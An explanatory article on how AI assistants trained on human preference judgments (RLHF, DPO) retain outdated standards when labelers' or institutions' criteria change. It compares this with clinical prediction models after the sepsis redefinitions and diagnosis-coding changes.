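# When human standards change after an AI assistant has been trained on them

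## What does it mean for a model to be left behind by the standard it was trained on?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained to give answers people approve of. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. At that stage it can continue a sentence, but it has no settled way of responding to a request. The developer then shapes its answers using human judgments of which of two answers is better and written rules on how the assistant should behave. Both express a standard, which is what the people who judge answers, or the institutions that write the rules, approve of at a given time.

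A model has been left behind when people's standards have changed and it still gives the answers they used to approve of. For example, readers who once found a warning responsible may come to see it as padding, or a company may rewrite its rules on medical questions. The model doesn't adapt, because its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stop changing when training ends. The recorded judgments used to train it also stay the same, and developers may reuse them for later models. Medicine has a longer record of the same problem, since professional bodies redefine diagnoses on known dates while prediction models keep the older definitions.

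Changes in human standards can make only part of an assistant's training outdated. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts asking who the president of the United States is with asking which of two short poems about a goldfish is better. Anyone can check the answer to the first question, but the second can be judged only by what people prefer. Developers train models on mathematics and programming partly with automatic checks of correctness. They use preferences for qualities such as tone, length and caution, where approval is the only measure.

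### How preference training works

OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), set the pattern for training assistants on human preferences. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers, who judge a model's answers. The labelers first wrote sample answers, and the developers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate these. The labelers then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded a set of paired comparisons, known as preference data.

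In one such pair, a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. Answer A gives a cautious estimate with several warnings, and answer B gives a number of days in one sentence. A labeler picks A. The training record holds the prompt, the winner and the loser, but usually not the reason for the choice. Lambert notes that even when labelers rate the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, developers have reduced the rating to a win or loss before training on it. He also warns that a winning answer need not be correct, only better than the other.

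A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the labelers' choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, written r. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 80% if A's reward is higher by 1.39, and 20% if it is lower by 1.39. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. For a single pair that many labelers have judged,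 the best-fitting difference is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, where p is the share of judgments that favor A.

In the last stage, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty of strength β keeps the assistant close to the model it started from.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, replaces the reward model's score r(A) with β log(π(A) / π₀(A)). Here π(A) is the probability that the assistant gives answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The developer then trains the assistant on the recorded pairs with the same loss as before. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says this removes both the separate reward-modeling stage and the reinforcement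 learning.

Neither method accounts for when a choice was made. Rafailov and colleagues assume that all the choices in a "static dataset" come from one hidden reward function, which depends only on the prompt and the answer. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that Bradley-Terry reward models and DPO both assume the reward is constant over time. Lambert traces this assumption to reinforcement learning's origins in control problems, where a given action in a given state earns a fixed return, but he writes that people's preferences "constantly drift throughout their experiences". *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points to a further assumption, that a person can judge an answer immediately, before seeing how the advice turns out.

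### A changed label and a changed case

Statisticians distinguish two ways the world can move away from a model's training data. In the definitions below, a case is the thing to be judged and a label is the verdict on it. In a definition shift, P(label given case) changes while P(case) stays the same. An input shift is the reverse. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) defines the two shifts this way but calls them "real concept drift" and "virtual drift". The terms vary between papers. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) lists several competing names and uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of cases and labels.

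A school that raises its pass mark from 50 to 60 creates a definition shift. The same exam paper, with 55 points, passes in spring and fails in autumn. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) illustrates input shift with a business that uses social and economic facts to make predictions about its customers. Over the years its customers might get older, so the business sees more cases of a kind that used to be rare, but the right prediction for a customer of any given description stays the same.

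A classifier draws a boundary between the cases that get one label and those that get the other. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) points out that a definition shift makes the existing boundary obsolete, whereas an input shift leaves it where it was. An input shift can still do harm, because a model may have learned the boundary badly in regions where it saw few examples. Preference training creates this problem by itself, because as the assistant improves against the reward model, it begins to write answers unlike any that labelers compared. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests collecting new rounds of data to address this.

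For an assistant, a case is a prompt with two answers, and the label is the answer that wins. If users who used to ask for poems now ask for code, that is an input shift. If labelers shown the same two answers about rice now pick the short one, that is a definition shift, which can happen without anyone changing their mind. Son and colleagues list a change in who is asked as one cause of shifting preferences, along with new information and cultural trends. For example, a company that moves its labeling to another country may get different verdicts on the same pairs, even if the new labelers' tastes haven't changed in years.

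### Outdated labels and other faults

An outdated label is a judgment that was correct under the standard in use when it was made but is wrong under the current one. Suppose the labeler who chose the cautious answer about rice was following instructions that put caution first. A supervisor who checked the choice that week would have found it correct. It became wrong later, when the instructions changed.

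A careless label is wrong from the moment it is made. For example, a tired labeler might click A when they meant B, and would correct the mistake after a rest. These errors fall roughly evenly on both sides, so collecting more judgments reduces their effect.

Other judgments are wrong from the start, even though the labeler paid attention. A labeler may prefer an answer because it sounds confident, although it cites a study that does not exist and the instructions already forbade invented facts. Collecting more judgments does little to average out such errors, because many labelers share the same weakness. Lambert's examples include preferring long answers and answers that flatter the user's opinions.

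An outdated fact is also different from a changed standard. When a country changes prime minister, the better answer to a question about who holds the office changes, but the standard, to name the person in office, stays the same. The formal definition above does not separate the two cases, since the same pair of answers to the same question now gets the opposite label. In practice, they need different fixes. An assistant with a search tool can look up the new prime minister, but a news search will do little to alter its inclination to add warnings, which is stored in its parameters.

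Existing work on preference data makes some of these distinctions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists "annotator drift", where labels change over time, separately from noise and from ambiguity, where two users want different things on the same day and neither judgment is out of date. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to address drift. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and divided changed answers by their cause. They argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue or inattention. Because a recorded choice doesn't show its cause, they find choices alone a poor guide to what changed.

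### Gradual drift and dated revision

Some standards change gradually. Labelers may tire of answers that open with a compliment, for example, and the share of judgments favoring such answers may fall over several years without any single day marking the change. Institutions, in contrast, change their standards by publishing new ones. When a developer issues a new version of its written standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out what the company wants its models to do, anyone who kept the dates of the judgments can sort them into those made before and after. The sorting will be imperfect, because labelers may take time to absorb a new text or may have begun to act on its ideas before it appeared.

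In the InstructGPT project, one of the field's founding projects, researchers trained the model on one standard and evaluated it by another. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions to labelers "evolved over the course of the project". At one point they asked labelers to mark whether an answer was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. A larger change came between training and testing. Labelers put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but in the final evaluations the researchers had them put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because this was what the team really cared about. When helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the same pair of answers could therefore get opposite verdicts in training and testing. The researchers did this knowingly, because training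 a model to refuse requests raised design problems that they left for later.

### Old judgments against new ones

In an invented example, a developer trains a model on 1,000 judgments of the pair of answers about rice, some made before a definition shift and some after. Of these, 800 date from before the shift, when labelers chose the cautious answer A 80% of the time. The other 200 are recent, and labelers chose A in only 20% of them.

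| Judgments | Number | Prefer A | Share for A | Best-fitting reward difference, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 640 | 80% | +1.39 |
| New | 200 | 40 | 20% | −1.39 |
| Pooled | 1,000 | 680 | 68% | +0.75 |

The pooled figure is ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75. Because it is positive, the reward model scores A above B and has learned the superseded verdict. The recent judgments have only reduced the difference between the two scores. The developer would need 800 new judgments, as many as there are old ones, to bring that difference to zero. With more than 800, the model would score B above A, by a small margin at first.

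This follows from the loss function, under which each judgment pulls the reward difference toward itself with a force equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. At a difference of 0.75, each of the 320 judgments for B pulls with a force of 0.68 and each of the 680 for A with a force of 0.32. The total force on each side is about 218, so the model settles at that difference. The force depends on how badly the model predicts a judgment, not on the judgment's age. Son and colleagues describe this as treating outdated data as equally important as fresh data. Their method, like others since, gives a judgment less weight as it ages.

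The final stage of training then strengthens the preference for A. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best assistant under the training objective gives each answer a probability proportional to the starting model's probability times e^(r/β). If the starting model found A and B equally likely and β is 0.1, a reward difference of about 0.75 makes A about 1,900 times as probable as B. Ouyang and colleagues set β at 0.02, which would raise the ratio much further. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a record in which nearly a third of the judgments favored B, including most of the recent ones, can still yield an assistant that almost never gives B.

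Real data are less clear-cut than the example. Labelers seldom judge the same pair years apart, because developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from their current models, so the reward model has to generalize across pairs that are only similar. It might partly separate the two periods by using clues to the date, such as a recent event mentioned in the prompt, but the loss does not require this, and a question about rice will contain no such clues. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) observes that when the target of training moves, the central problem is conflict between preferences more than forgetting. In the example, the model has retained all 1,000 judgments but averaged two sets that contradict each other.

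The training method treats that contradiction as noise because disagreement is normal in preference data. Lambert describes Bradley-Terry as treating observed choices as a "noisy reflection" of fixed underlying strengths, so a split vote can only mean that two answers are close in quality. That is often a fair interpretation. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, labelers agreed 72% of the time, and the researchers themselves agreed on only 73% of comparisons. Averaging helps when a single standard underlies the judgments. In the summarization project, taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

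When the standard has moved, the same remedy strengthens the outdated preference. If the developer draws judgments about the rice answers three at a time from the mixed pool and keeps the majority verdict, the share favoring A, the cautious answer, rises from 68% to about 76%. An ordinary accuracy test is also unlikely to reveal the problem. A reward model that always prefers the cautious answer would agree with 68% of the judgments in a test set drawn from the mixed pool, but with only 20% of the recent ones. The 68% would look ordinary, since the InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of their own training labelers 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time.

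## What happened to clinical models when diagnoses were redefined?

Hospitals use prediction models to estimate which patients will soon become seriously ill. Developers train these models on past patient records with labels such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis". When experts redefine the diagnosis, some of those labels become outdated, just as the old judgments about the rice answers did. Researchers can often use the same records to relabel patients under the new definition, which lets them measure how outdated labels affect a model.

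### Three definitions of sepsis

Much of this evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Sepsis in silico* explains that doctors have no definitive test for it. They rely instead on criteria that expert panels have revised twice.

An American panel wrote the first criteria, known as Sepsis-1, in 1991. According to *Raising concerns about the Sepsis-3 definitions*, the panel defined sepsis as a systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) due to infection, meaning an infection with signs of inflammation throughout the body. *Improving Compliance with the CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle* lists four such signs, of which a patient must show at least two:

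- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats per minute
- more than 20 breaths per minute, or a low level of carbon dioxide in the blood
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimeter, or more than 10% immature white cells

Patients whose organs were also failing had "severe sepsis". According to *Sepsis in Burns*, a second conference in 2001 produced Sepsis-2, which added more signs and laboratory markers but kept inflammation at the center.

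The third definition, Sepsis-3, appeared in 2016 and defined sepsis by organ dysfunction instead of inflammation. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* give its criteria as a suspected or documented infection and a rise of at least two points in the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which goes up as organs fail. Sepsis-3 also dropped the category of severe sepsis, since all sepsis now involved failing organs.

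A patient with pneumonia, a temperature of 38.5°C, a heart rate of 100 and healthy organs has sepsis under the first two definitions but not under the third. A patient whose infection has raised their SOFA score by two points, but who shows only one sign of inflammation, has sepsis only under the third. *Sepsis in silico* reports criticism that the newer criteria may identify patients later in the illness.

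In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) use the change from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3 as an example of a "definition-level shift", a change in how medicine measures, codes or understands a condition. They warn that models can become "time-locked" to outdated clinical standards. Their term refers to the source of a change, whereas "definition shift", as used earlier, refers only to a statistical pattern. A new official definition usually produces that pattern, but a change in doctors' habits or in what insurers pay for can also produce it.

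### Two standards in force at once

US quality reporting kept an older definition of sepsis. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the country's main public health insurance programs, introduced a measure of sepsis care called SEP-1 in October 2015, shortly before Sepsis-3 appeared. Hospital staff review up to 20 cases a month for SEP-1, according to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*. They check whether each patient had severe sepsis or septic shock and received the required treatment in time.

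The Quality Reporting Center (2023), which trains hospitals in federal reporting, counts a patient as having severe sepsis if a documented infection, at least two signs of SIRS, and organ dysfunction occur within six hours of each other, or if a clinician records a diagnosis of severe sepsis. Its *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025) still uses SIRS and the category of severe sepsis. For its *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) in May, the Center invited hospitals in both the federal reporting program and the program that ties payment to quality. The international treatment guidelines, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), meanwhile define sepsis by acute organ dysfunction. American hospitals have thus worked with two standards for about a decade.

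The federal SEP-1 standard and Sepsis-3 overlap considerably. The Michigan Hospital Medicine Safety Consortium's *Differences in the CMS and HMS Sepsis Initiatives* (2023) describes SEP-1 as focusing on severe sepsis "according to the Sepsis-3 definition", because both require organ dysfunction. They differ more over septic shock, the most dangerous form. A comparison by EB Medicine, a medical education publisher, shows that SEP-1 accepts a blood lactate level of at least 4 mmol/L, even if the patient doesn't need drugs to maintain blood pressure. Sepsis-3 requires both the need for those drugs and a lactate level that remains above 2 mmol/L after fluids. A patient with severe sepsis, a lactate level of 4.5 mmol/L and stable blood pressure without drugs therefore has septic shock under SEP-1 but not under Sepsis-3.

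Kalantari, Mallemat and Weingart argued in *Sepsis Definitions* (2017) that medicine had no gold standard for sepsis and that CMS had settled on its definitions too early. Because two standards coexist, a label used to build a prediction model can be outdated for one purpose and current for another. Labels that require SIRS, for example, are still the right ones for predicting which patients a hospital will report under SEP-1.

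CMS also revises its standard in small steps. From January 2025, a doctor's order for a federally approved sepsis biomarker test could count as documentation of a suspected infection, whatever the result. The same patient record could therefore fail the infection criterion in 2024 and meet it in 2025, although nobody had announced a new definition of sepsis.

### A simulated redefinition

A team that included staff of Dascena, a company with its own commercial sepsis-prediction software, directly tested how redefining a diagnosis affects a model. The work appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. The team used records of 112,972 visits to four hospitals between January 2018 and January 2022. The models used the previous 48 hours of a patient's vital signs and laboratory results, along with age and gender, to estimate the probability of sepsis 24 hours later.

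Sepsis-3 was already two years old when these records began, so the researchers simulated the change. They applied a Sepsis-1 label to the 74,426 encounters before January 1, 2021, and a Sepsis-3 label to the 38,546 after it. They trained one model on the earlier encounters and did not update it. To imitate a hospital that keeps its model up to date, they also trained a series of new models in eight steps. At each step, they added the next 4,000 encounters to the training data, trained a new model on the whole set, and compared it with the original model on the 4,000 encounters that followed. Their main method was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

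The researchers measured performance mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which other studies often shorten to AUC. It is the probability that the model estimates a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than for a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because only the order of the patients matters, halving every estimated risk would leave the AUROC unchanged.

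Retraining the model on mixed labels gave it a lower AUROC than the untouched model at most of the eight steps, particularly the first few. The retrained model seemed to catch up toward the end, but the researchers ran out of data. The new labels covered only about 5% of the training encounters at the first step and 30% at the eighth. Dropping the oldest encounters while adding new ones did not help. If the researchers dropped as many as they added, more than half of the encounters would still have carried old labels at the last step.

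The researchers then relabeled all the earlier encounters under Sepsis-3 and retrained the model on the complete set. At the last step, the retrained model had an AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.852 for the model that was never updated.

### How much harm did the redefinition do?

Most of the 0.025 gap came from something other than the redefinition. In a separate run with the same dates, the researchers used Sepsis-3 labels throughout, so the definition never changed. The untouched model still ended 0.021 below the retrained one, at 0.853 versus 0.874. Together, the two runs cover four ways of training a model, all tested on patients with Sepsis-3 labels.

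| Training data | Earlier encounters labeled under Sepsis-1 | Earlier encounters labeled under Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier encounters only | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Earlier encounters plus new ones labeled under Sepsis-3 | Worse than the untouched model at most steps | 0.874 in one run, 0.877 in the other |

The first row isolates the effect of the definition. A model trained on the old definition ranked patients almost as well as one trained on the current definition. The difference was 0.001, smaller than the 0.003 difference between two models that apparently had the same training data (0.874 and 0.877). Relabeling the old encounters without adding new ones would therefore have barely improved the ranking.

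Adding recent encounters helped more, raising the AUROC by about 0.02 when all the labels followed one definition. With mixed labels, the hospital lost that gain, and for most of the period it would have done better not to update the model. In this simulation, relabeling was useful mainly because it let the model learn from new patients without learning from contradictory labels.

The researchers attribute the untouched model's good performance to the similarity of the two labels. Many patients with failing organs also show signs of inflammation, so a model trained to detect one will often detect the other. A redefinition that changed more labels would presumably reduce performance more.

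It is harder to explain why mixed labels did worse than old labels alone. In the rice example, adding recent judgments moved the model toward the new verdict, though not far enough. By the same reasoning, a model trained on some Sepsis-3 labels should have come closer to Sepsis-3 than a model trained on none. The researchers blame the mixing but do not explain how it did harm. The new labels may have been unevenly spread across types of patient. Suppose a certain blood test became more common in 2021 and fewer patients met the new definition than the old. A model trained on both periods might treat the test as a sign of lower sepsis risk, when it only indicates that the patient came later. The model would then rank tested patients too low for sepsis risk.

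The results for a second type of model, a recurrent neural network, are inconclusive. The researchers updated it using only the new encounters, so no round of training combined old and new labels, yet the trends were similar. Its results were also mixed in the runs without a redefinition, which the researchers attribute partly to how they updated it.

AUROC could also understate the harm, because it doesn't measure calibration, the match between estimated risks and actual outcomes. Among patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10% should develop sepsis. If a new definition halved the number of patients with sepsis, a model trained on the old definition could rank every patient correctly and still estimate twice the true risk. The researchers checked calibration by comparing observed with expected cases, and the fully relabeled model did significantly better than the untouched one. Retraining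 also generally improved calibration in the run without a redefinition, so the new definition can't account for all of the improvement. The finding that the redefinition did little harm therefore holds for ranking but is less certain for the estimated risks.

The benefit of full relabeling was also less clear at a practical alert threshold. The researchers set each model to catch 80% of the patients who developed sepsis, then measured how much more common sepsis was among the patients it flagged than among patients overall. On that measure, the relabeled and untouched models were hard to tell apart.

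The simulation has other limits. The hospitals' data lacked the Glasgow Coma Scale, a rating of consciousness that forms part of the SOFA score, so the Sepsis-3 label could miss patients whose main sign of organ failure was confusion or coma. The simulation switched definitions overnight, whereas doctors may take years to adopt a new one. The patients also changed during the pandemic, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of this from those of the change in labels.

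Dascena's commercial interest matters most for another of the study's conclusions, that sepsis models will probably need less monitoring and retraining than models in fields where data change continuously. That claim benefits Dascena as a seller of sepsis models. The company has less obvious reason to want the result on mixed labels, because that result means updating a model takes more work.

Relabeling took little effort here because a computer could apply the new criteria to stored measurements. The researchers note that it could take far more in other areas, such as heart imaging. Preference data pose a similar difficulty because someone has to judge the examples again.

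### New codes for the same conditions

A model can also fail when its target stays the same but hospitals change how they record the information it uses. The health news outlet STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) investigated this with records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *AI Gone Astray*, the technical account by Yang, Karstens and colleagues, describes models that predicted sepsis six hours ahead in intensive care. The researchers trained the models on patients from 2008 to 2010, tested them on patients up to 2019, and applied the Sepsis-3 definition to every year so that the target stayed the same.

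The researchers had no access to the commercial models of Dascena and Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, so they built their own from the companies' published lists of inputs. Dascena's list contains age and six vital signs, while Epic's has more than 40 items, including laboratory results, medication and chronic illnesses. The table gives the AUC of the recurrent neural networks.

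| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic list | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Epic list without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Dascena list | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

According to Halamka and Cerrato's summary in *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms*, the model using the full Epic list began at 0.73 and had fallen below 0.60 by the end of 2015. In October 2015 the hospital had switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the codes hospitals use to record diagnoses. The model had been trained on ICD-9 codes. After the switch, a patient's diabetes had a code that was not in the training data, so the model treated the patient as having no record of diabetes.

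Yang and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the model without the inputs for nine chronic conditions, which raised its AUC for the last period from 0.525 to 0.671. Those inputs added very little when the researchers trained and tested on all years together. The model scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without them. The damage also depended on the type of model. Logistic regression, a simpler model, lost about 0.08 over the decade with or without those inputs.

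Even without the codes, the neural network performed worse in the last period. This may be partly because the label depends on what doctors order. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which the researchers defined as a doctor ordering antibiotics and laboratory cultures at about the same time. Over the decade, doctors took fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and screening tests for the resistant bacterium MRSA fell by 86%. The average recorded onset of sepsis moved from 9 to 12 hours after admission to the unit. Under the same definition, two patients with the same illness could get different onset times in different years because their doctors ordered tests at different times.

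Clinicians told the researchers that hospital acquisitions and partnerships might have changed the mix of patients and how staff took samples. Halamka and Cerrato also blame acquisitions, citing Lahey Health, which joined in 2019. That merger came too late to explain the 2015 drop, so it could only have affected the last period.

### A new formula for kidney function

A change in how diagnoses are recorded can also make a sound model appear to fail. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) examined 242 medical outcomes among more than 1.6 million insured patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. For each outcome and year, they trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's, then tested both on current patients. If the newer model did significantly better, they counted the outcome as having shifted.

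One outcome was a low estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. Laboratories calculate it from a blood test, and a value below 60 corresponds to stage 3 kidney disease. Between 2017 and 2018, most laboratories in the data switched from the MDRD formula to the CKD-EPI formula. The database stored each formula's results under a separate heading.

A model trained in 2017 to predict a low MDRD result could correctly pick out a patient with failing kidneys in 2018, but the prediction counted as wrong if the laboratory had used CKD-EPI, because the database then contained no low MDRD result. A 2017 model for low CKD-EPI results missed many patients in 2018 because it had learned only from the few laboratories that switched early.

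Ji and colleagues merged the six eGFR outcomes in the database into one that counted any result below 60. The models from 2017 and 2018 then both scored about 0.91 on the 2018 patients. The older model didn't need retraining, because the patterns it had learned about kidney disease still held and only the name of the target had changed.

This repair works when the old and new labels mean nearly the same thing. For the same blood sample, one formula can put a patient below 60 and the other above it, and merging the labels ignores this difference. It probably affected few patients, since the merged outcome stayed at about 2.5% to 3.1% throughout the study. Merging the sepsis definitions would be harder to justify, because Sepsis-3 deliberately excludes patients whom Sepsis-1 included.

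### Labels from codes and labels from laboratory tests

If changes in coding practice make labels drift, labels based on codes should be less stable than labels based on measurements. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, found some evidence of this at two German hospitals. They trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at each hospital and tested them on later patients, up to 2021. The sepsis and delirium labels came from the ICD codes that staff assigned at discharge, while the kidney injury label came from published criteria that use laboratory values.

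None of the six models showed a significant change in AUROC between years, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the specialized heart and diabetes center. Calibration did not shift for either kidney model. Kidney injury was much more common than the other conditions, so the researchers tested whether small numbers caused the difference by reducing the size of the kidney dataset and then the share of patients with the injury. Calibration remained stable both times, which counts against that explanation.

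The researchers suggest that discharge codes are more vulnerable to changes in coding policy than laboratory criteria. They present this as a hypothesis and did not examine the coding policies. Their data support it only partly, because the delirium model at the heart and diabetes center used codes but showed no evident shift. The data cover only three conditions at two hospitals, so some other difference between the conditions could also explain the pattern.

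The shifts had little practical effect. The researchers weighed the benefit of correct alerts against the harm of false ones and found no significant change between years. At the community hospital, however, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis had not become more common. The researchers think the share rose because patient records had grown longer, which would mean the inputs had changed.

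Before they began, the researchers had also discarded cases from before 2017 because the labels were unreliable. Recorded delirium was much rarer in the early years at the heart and diabetes center, and the increase coincided with a campaign to improve its recognition. Staff had applied the same diagnosis differently as they learned to notice the condition, and there was no new definition in 2017.

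### Clinical drift with other causes

Most of the measured decline in clinical models' performance has no clear link to a redefined diagnosis. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to identify high-risk patients. The model predicts whether a patient will die or be hospitalized within 90 days, an outcome that doesn't depend on how any disease is defined. The study covered more than 7 million veterans between 2016 and 2021.

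Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, the share who died or entered a hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this meant 18,288 more false alarms. They found no significant decline before the pandemic, and the AUC was stable throughout. They link the drift to falling rates of hospitalization and death and to changes in how patients used care, such as the move to telehealth.

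The fall in the outcome rate can account for nearly all of the first figure. Over the same period, the share of patients who died or were hospitalized fell by 21% overall, from 3.76% to 2.97%, and by 22% among high-scoring patients. In both years, a high-scoring patient was almost five times as likely as the average patient to have the outcome. The model had become less useful for its purpose, though it separated high from low risk about as well as before.

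The pandemic also caused much of the change in the insurance data. Of the 1,010 combinations of outcome and year that Ji and colleagues tested, 98 showed a shift across all patients, and 62 of those were in 2020. Recording changes such as the new kidney formula mattered more in earlier years, when laboratory results made up 32 of the 36 shifts. The four-hospital sepsis simulation also suggests that the pandemic had a large effect. In a run that began in July 2020 and used Sepsis-3 throughout, the model that was not retrained ended at 0.811 and the retrained one at 0.868. That gap of 0.057 is more than twice the gap in the run with a redefinition.

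Missing and late data can also degrade a model's performance. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four unaltered AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months. The sepsis system's AUROC fell from 0.80 to 0.79 in the first six months and then to 0.75. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell sooner, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then to 0.69. A slope below 1 means that high risk estimates are too high and low ones too low. Across the four systems, the decline in calibration was much more closely associated with missing and delayed inputs than with changes in the patient population. These associations do not establish cause, and the study did not test whether doctors had changed how they diagnosed sepsis. Kopanitsa also cautions that using a system can influence the outcomes used to monitor it.

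Changes in payment rules can also produce the statistical pattern of a definition shift. Ji and colleagues found that the share of heart failure patients who received an inpatient consultation, a visit from another specialist during a hospital stay, fell from 7.5% to 1.8% in 2019, after Medicare stopped paying for such consultations. Patients with the same records were now less likely to receive one, although nobody had redefined heart failure or consultation.

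Butler and colleagues argue that the statistical pattern alone is therefore a poor guide to choosing a remedy. Besides definition-level shifts, they describe changes in the patient population and in how hospitals select, treat and record patients. They think several parts of the data usually change together in healthcare, and their categories can overlap. In their invented example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital, and investigators give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient. The investigators needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

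## Is a judgment about an assistant's answer like a diagnosis?

The sepsis studies can guide the training of assistants only as far as a labeler's choice between two answers resembles a diagnosis. The two are most alike in that neither has a definitive test, so someone has to decide what counts. Expert panels do this for sepsis, and OpenAI does it when it writes rules for its models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of how it writes these rules, describes models as often working where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". OpenAI thinks a more intelligent model wouldn't remove this difficulty, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make.

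In both medicine and labeling, verdicts on the same cases can change even when no one has rewritten a definition. Butler and colleagues cite the "Will Rogers" phenomenon in cancer care, in which more sensitive diagnostic tools move patients from one disease stage to another although their health and treatment haven't changed. Something similar probably happens in labeling. Suppose a developer gives its labelers a search engine, and they begin to reject answers that cite invented studies. Earlier labelers accepted such answers because they couldn't check the citations. The rule against invented facts hasn't changed, so the earlier judgments were mistakes rather than outdated labels, but the record shows only that the verdicts changed.

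A standard may also gain a new category. Butler and colleagues note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a similar addition to the Model Spec in October 2025, a section that discourages language likely to leave users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Before then, labelers who compared two affectionate answers may have judged them on warmth.

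Hospitals and AI developers both keep their old labels and add new ones. In the sepsis simulation, this mixture was mostly worse than the old labels alone. Whether preference data would behave the same way depends on several differences between preference judgments and diagnoses.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the Sepsis-3 definition, a change in readers' preferences, such as growing tired of warnings about rice, has no publication date or numerical threshold. Even a dated rule for an assistant usually needs interpretation. In a sample conversation in OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the recommended reply to a user who insists that the Earth is flat is "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance that models should acknowledge the feelings of users who express "ungrounded beliefs" without reinforcing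 inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. Because this guidance is in a section on self-harm, delusions and mania, one labeler might apply it to the flat-Earth believer and another might not.

A change in standards is harder to handle for an assistant than for a diagnosis. A developer often has no date that separates data labeled under the old standard from data labeled under the new one, and labelers who have read the same new rule can still disagree about what it requires. But the developer has the advantage of writing its own rules and knowing in advance when they will change, while a hospital has to wait for outside experts to revise the criteria for a diagnosis.

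Relabeling preferences is also more expensive, because a person or another model has to read each old pair again, whereas a computer could recalculate the sepsis labels. But a preference record is normally more complete than a patient's chart. It contains the prompt and the two answers, which were all that the labeler saw. A chart contains only what staff happened to measure, and the four hospitals in the sepsis simulation had no coma scores.

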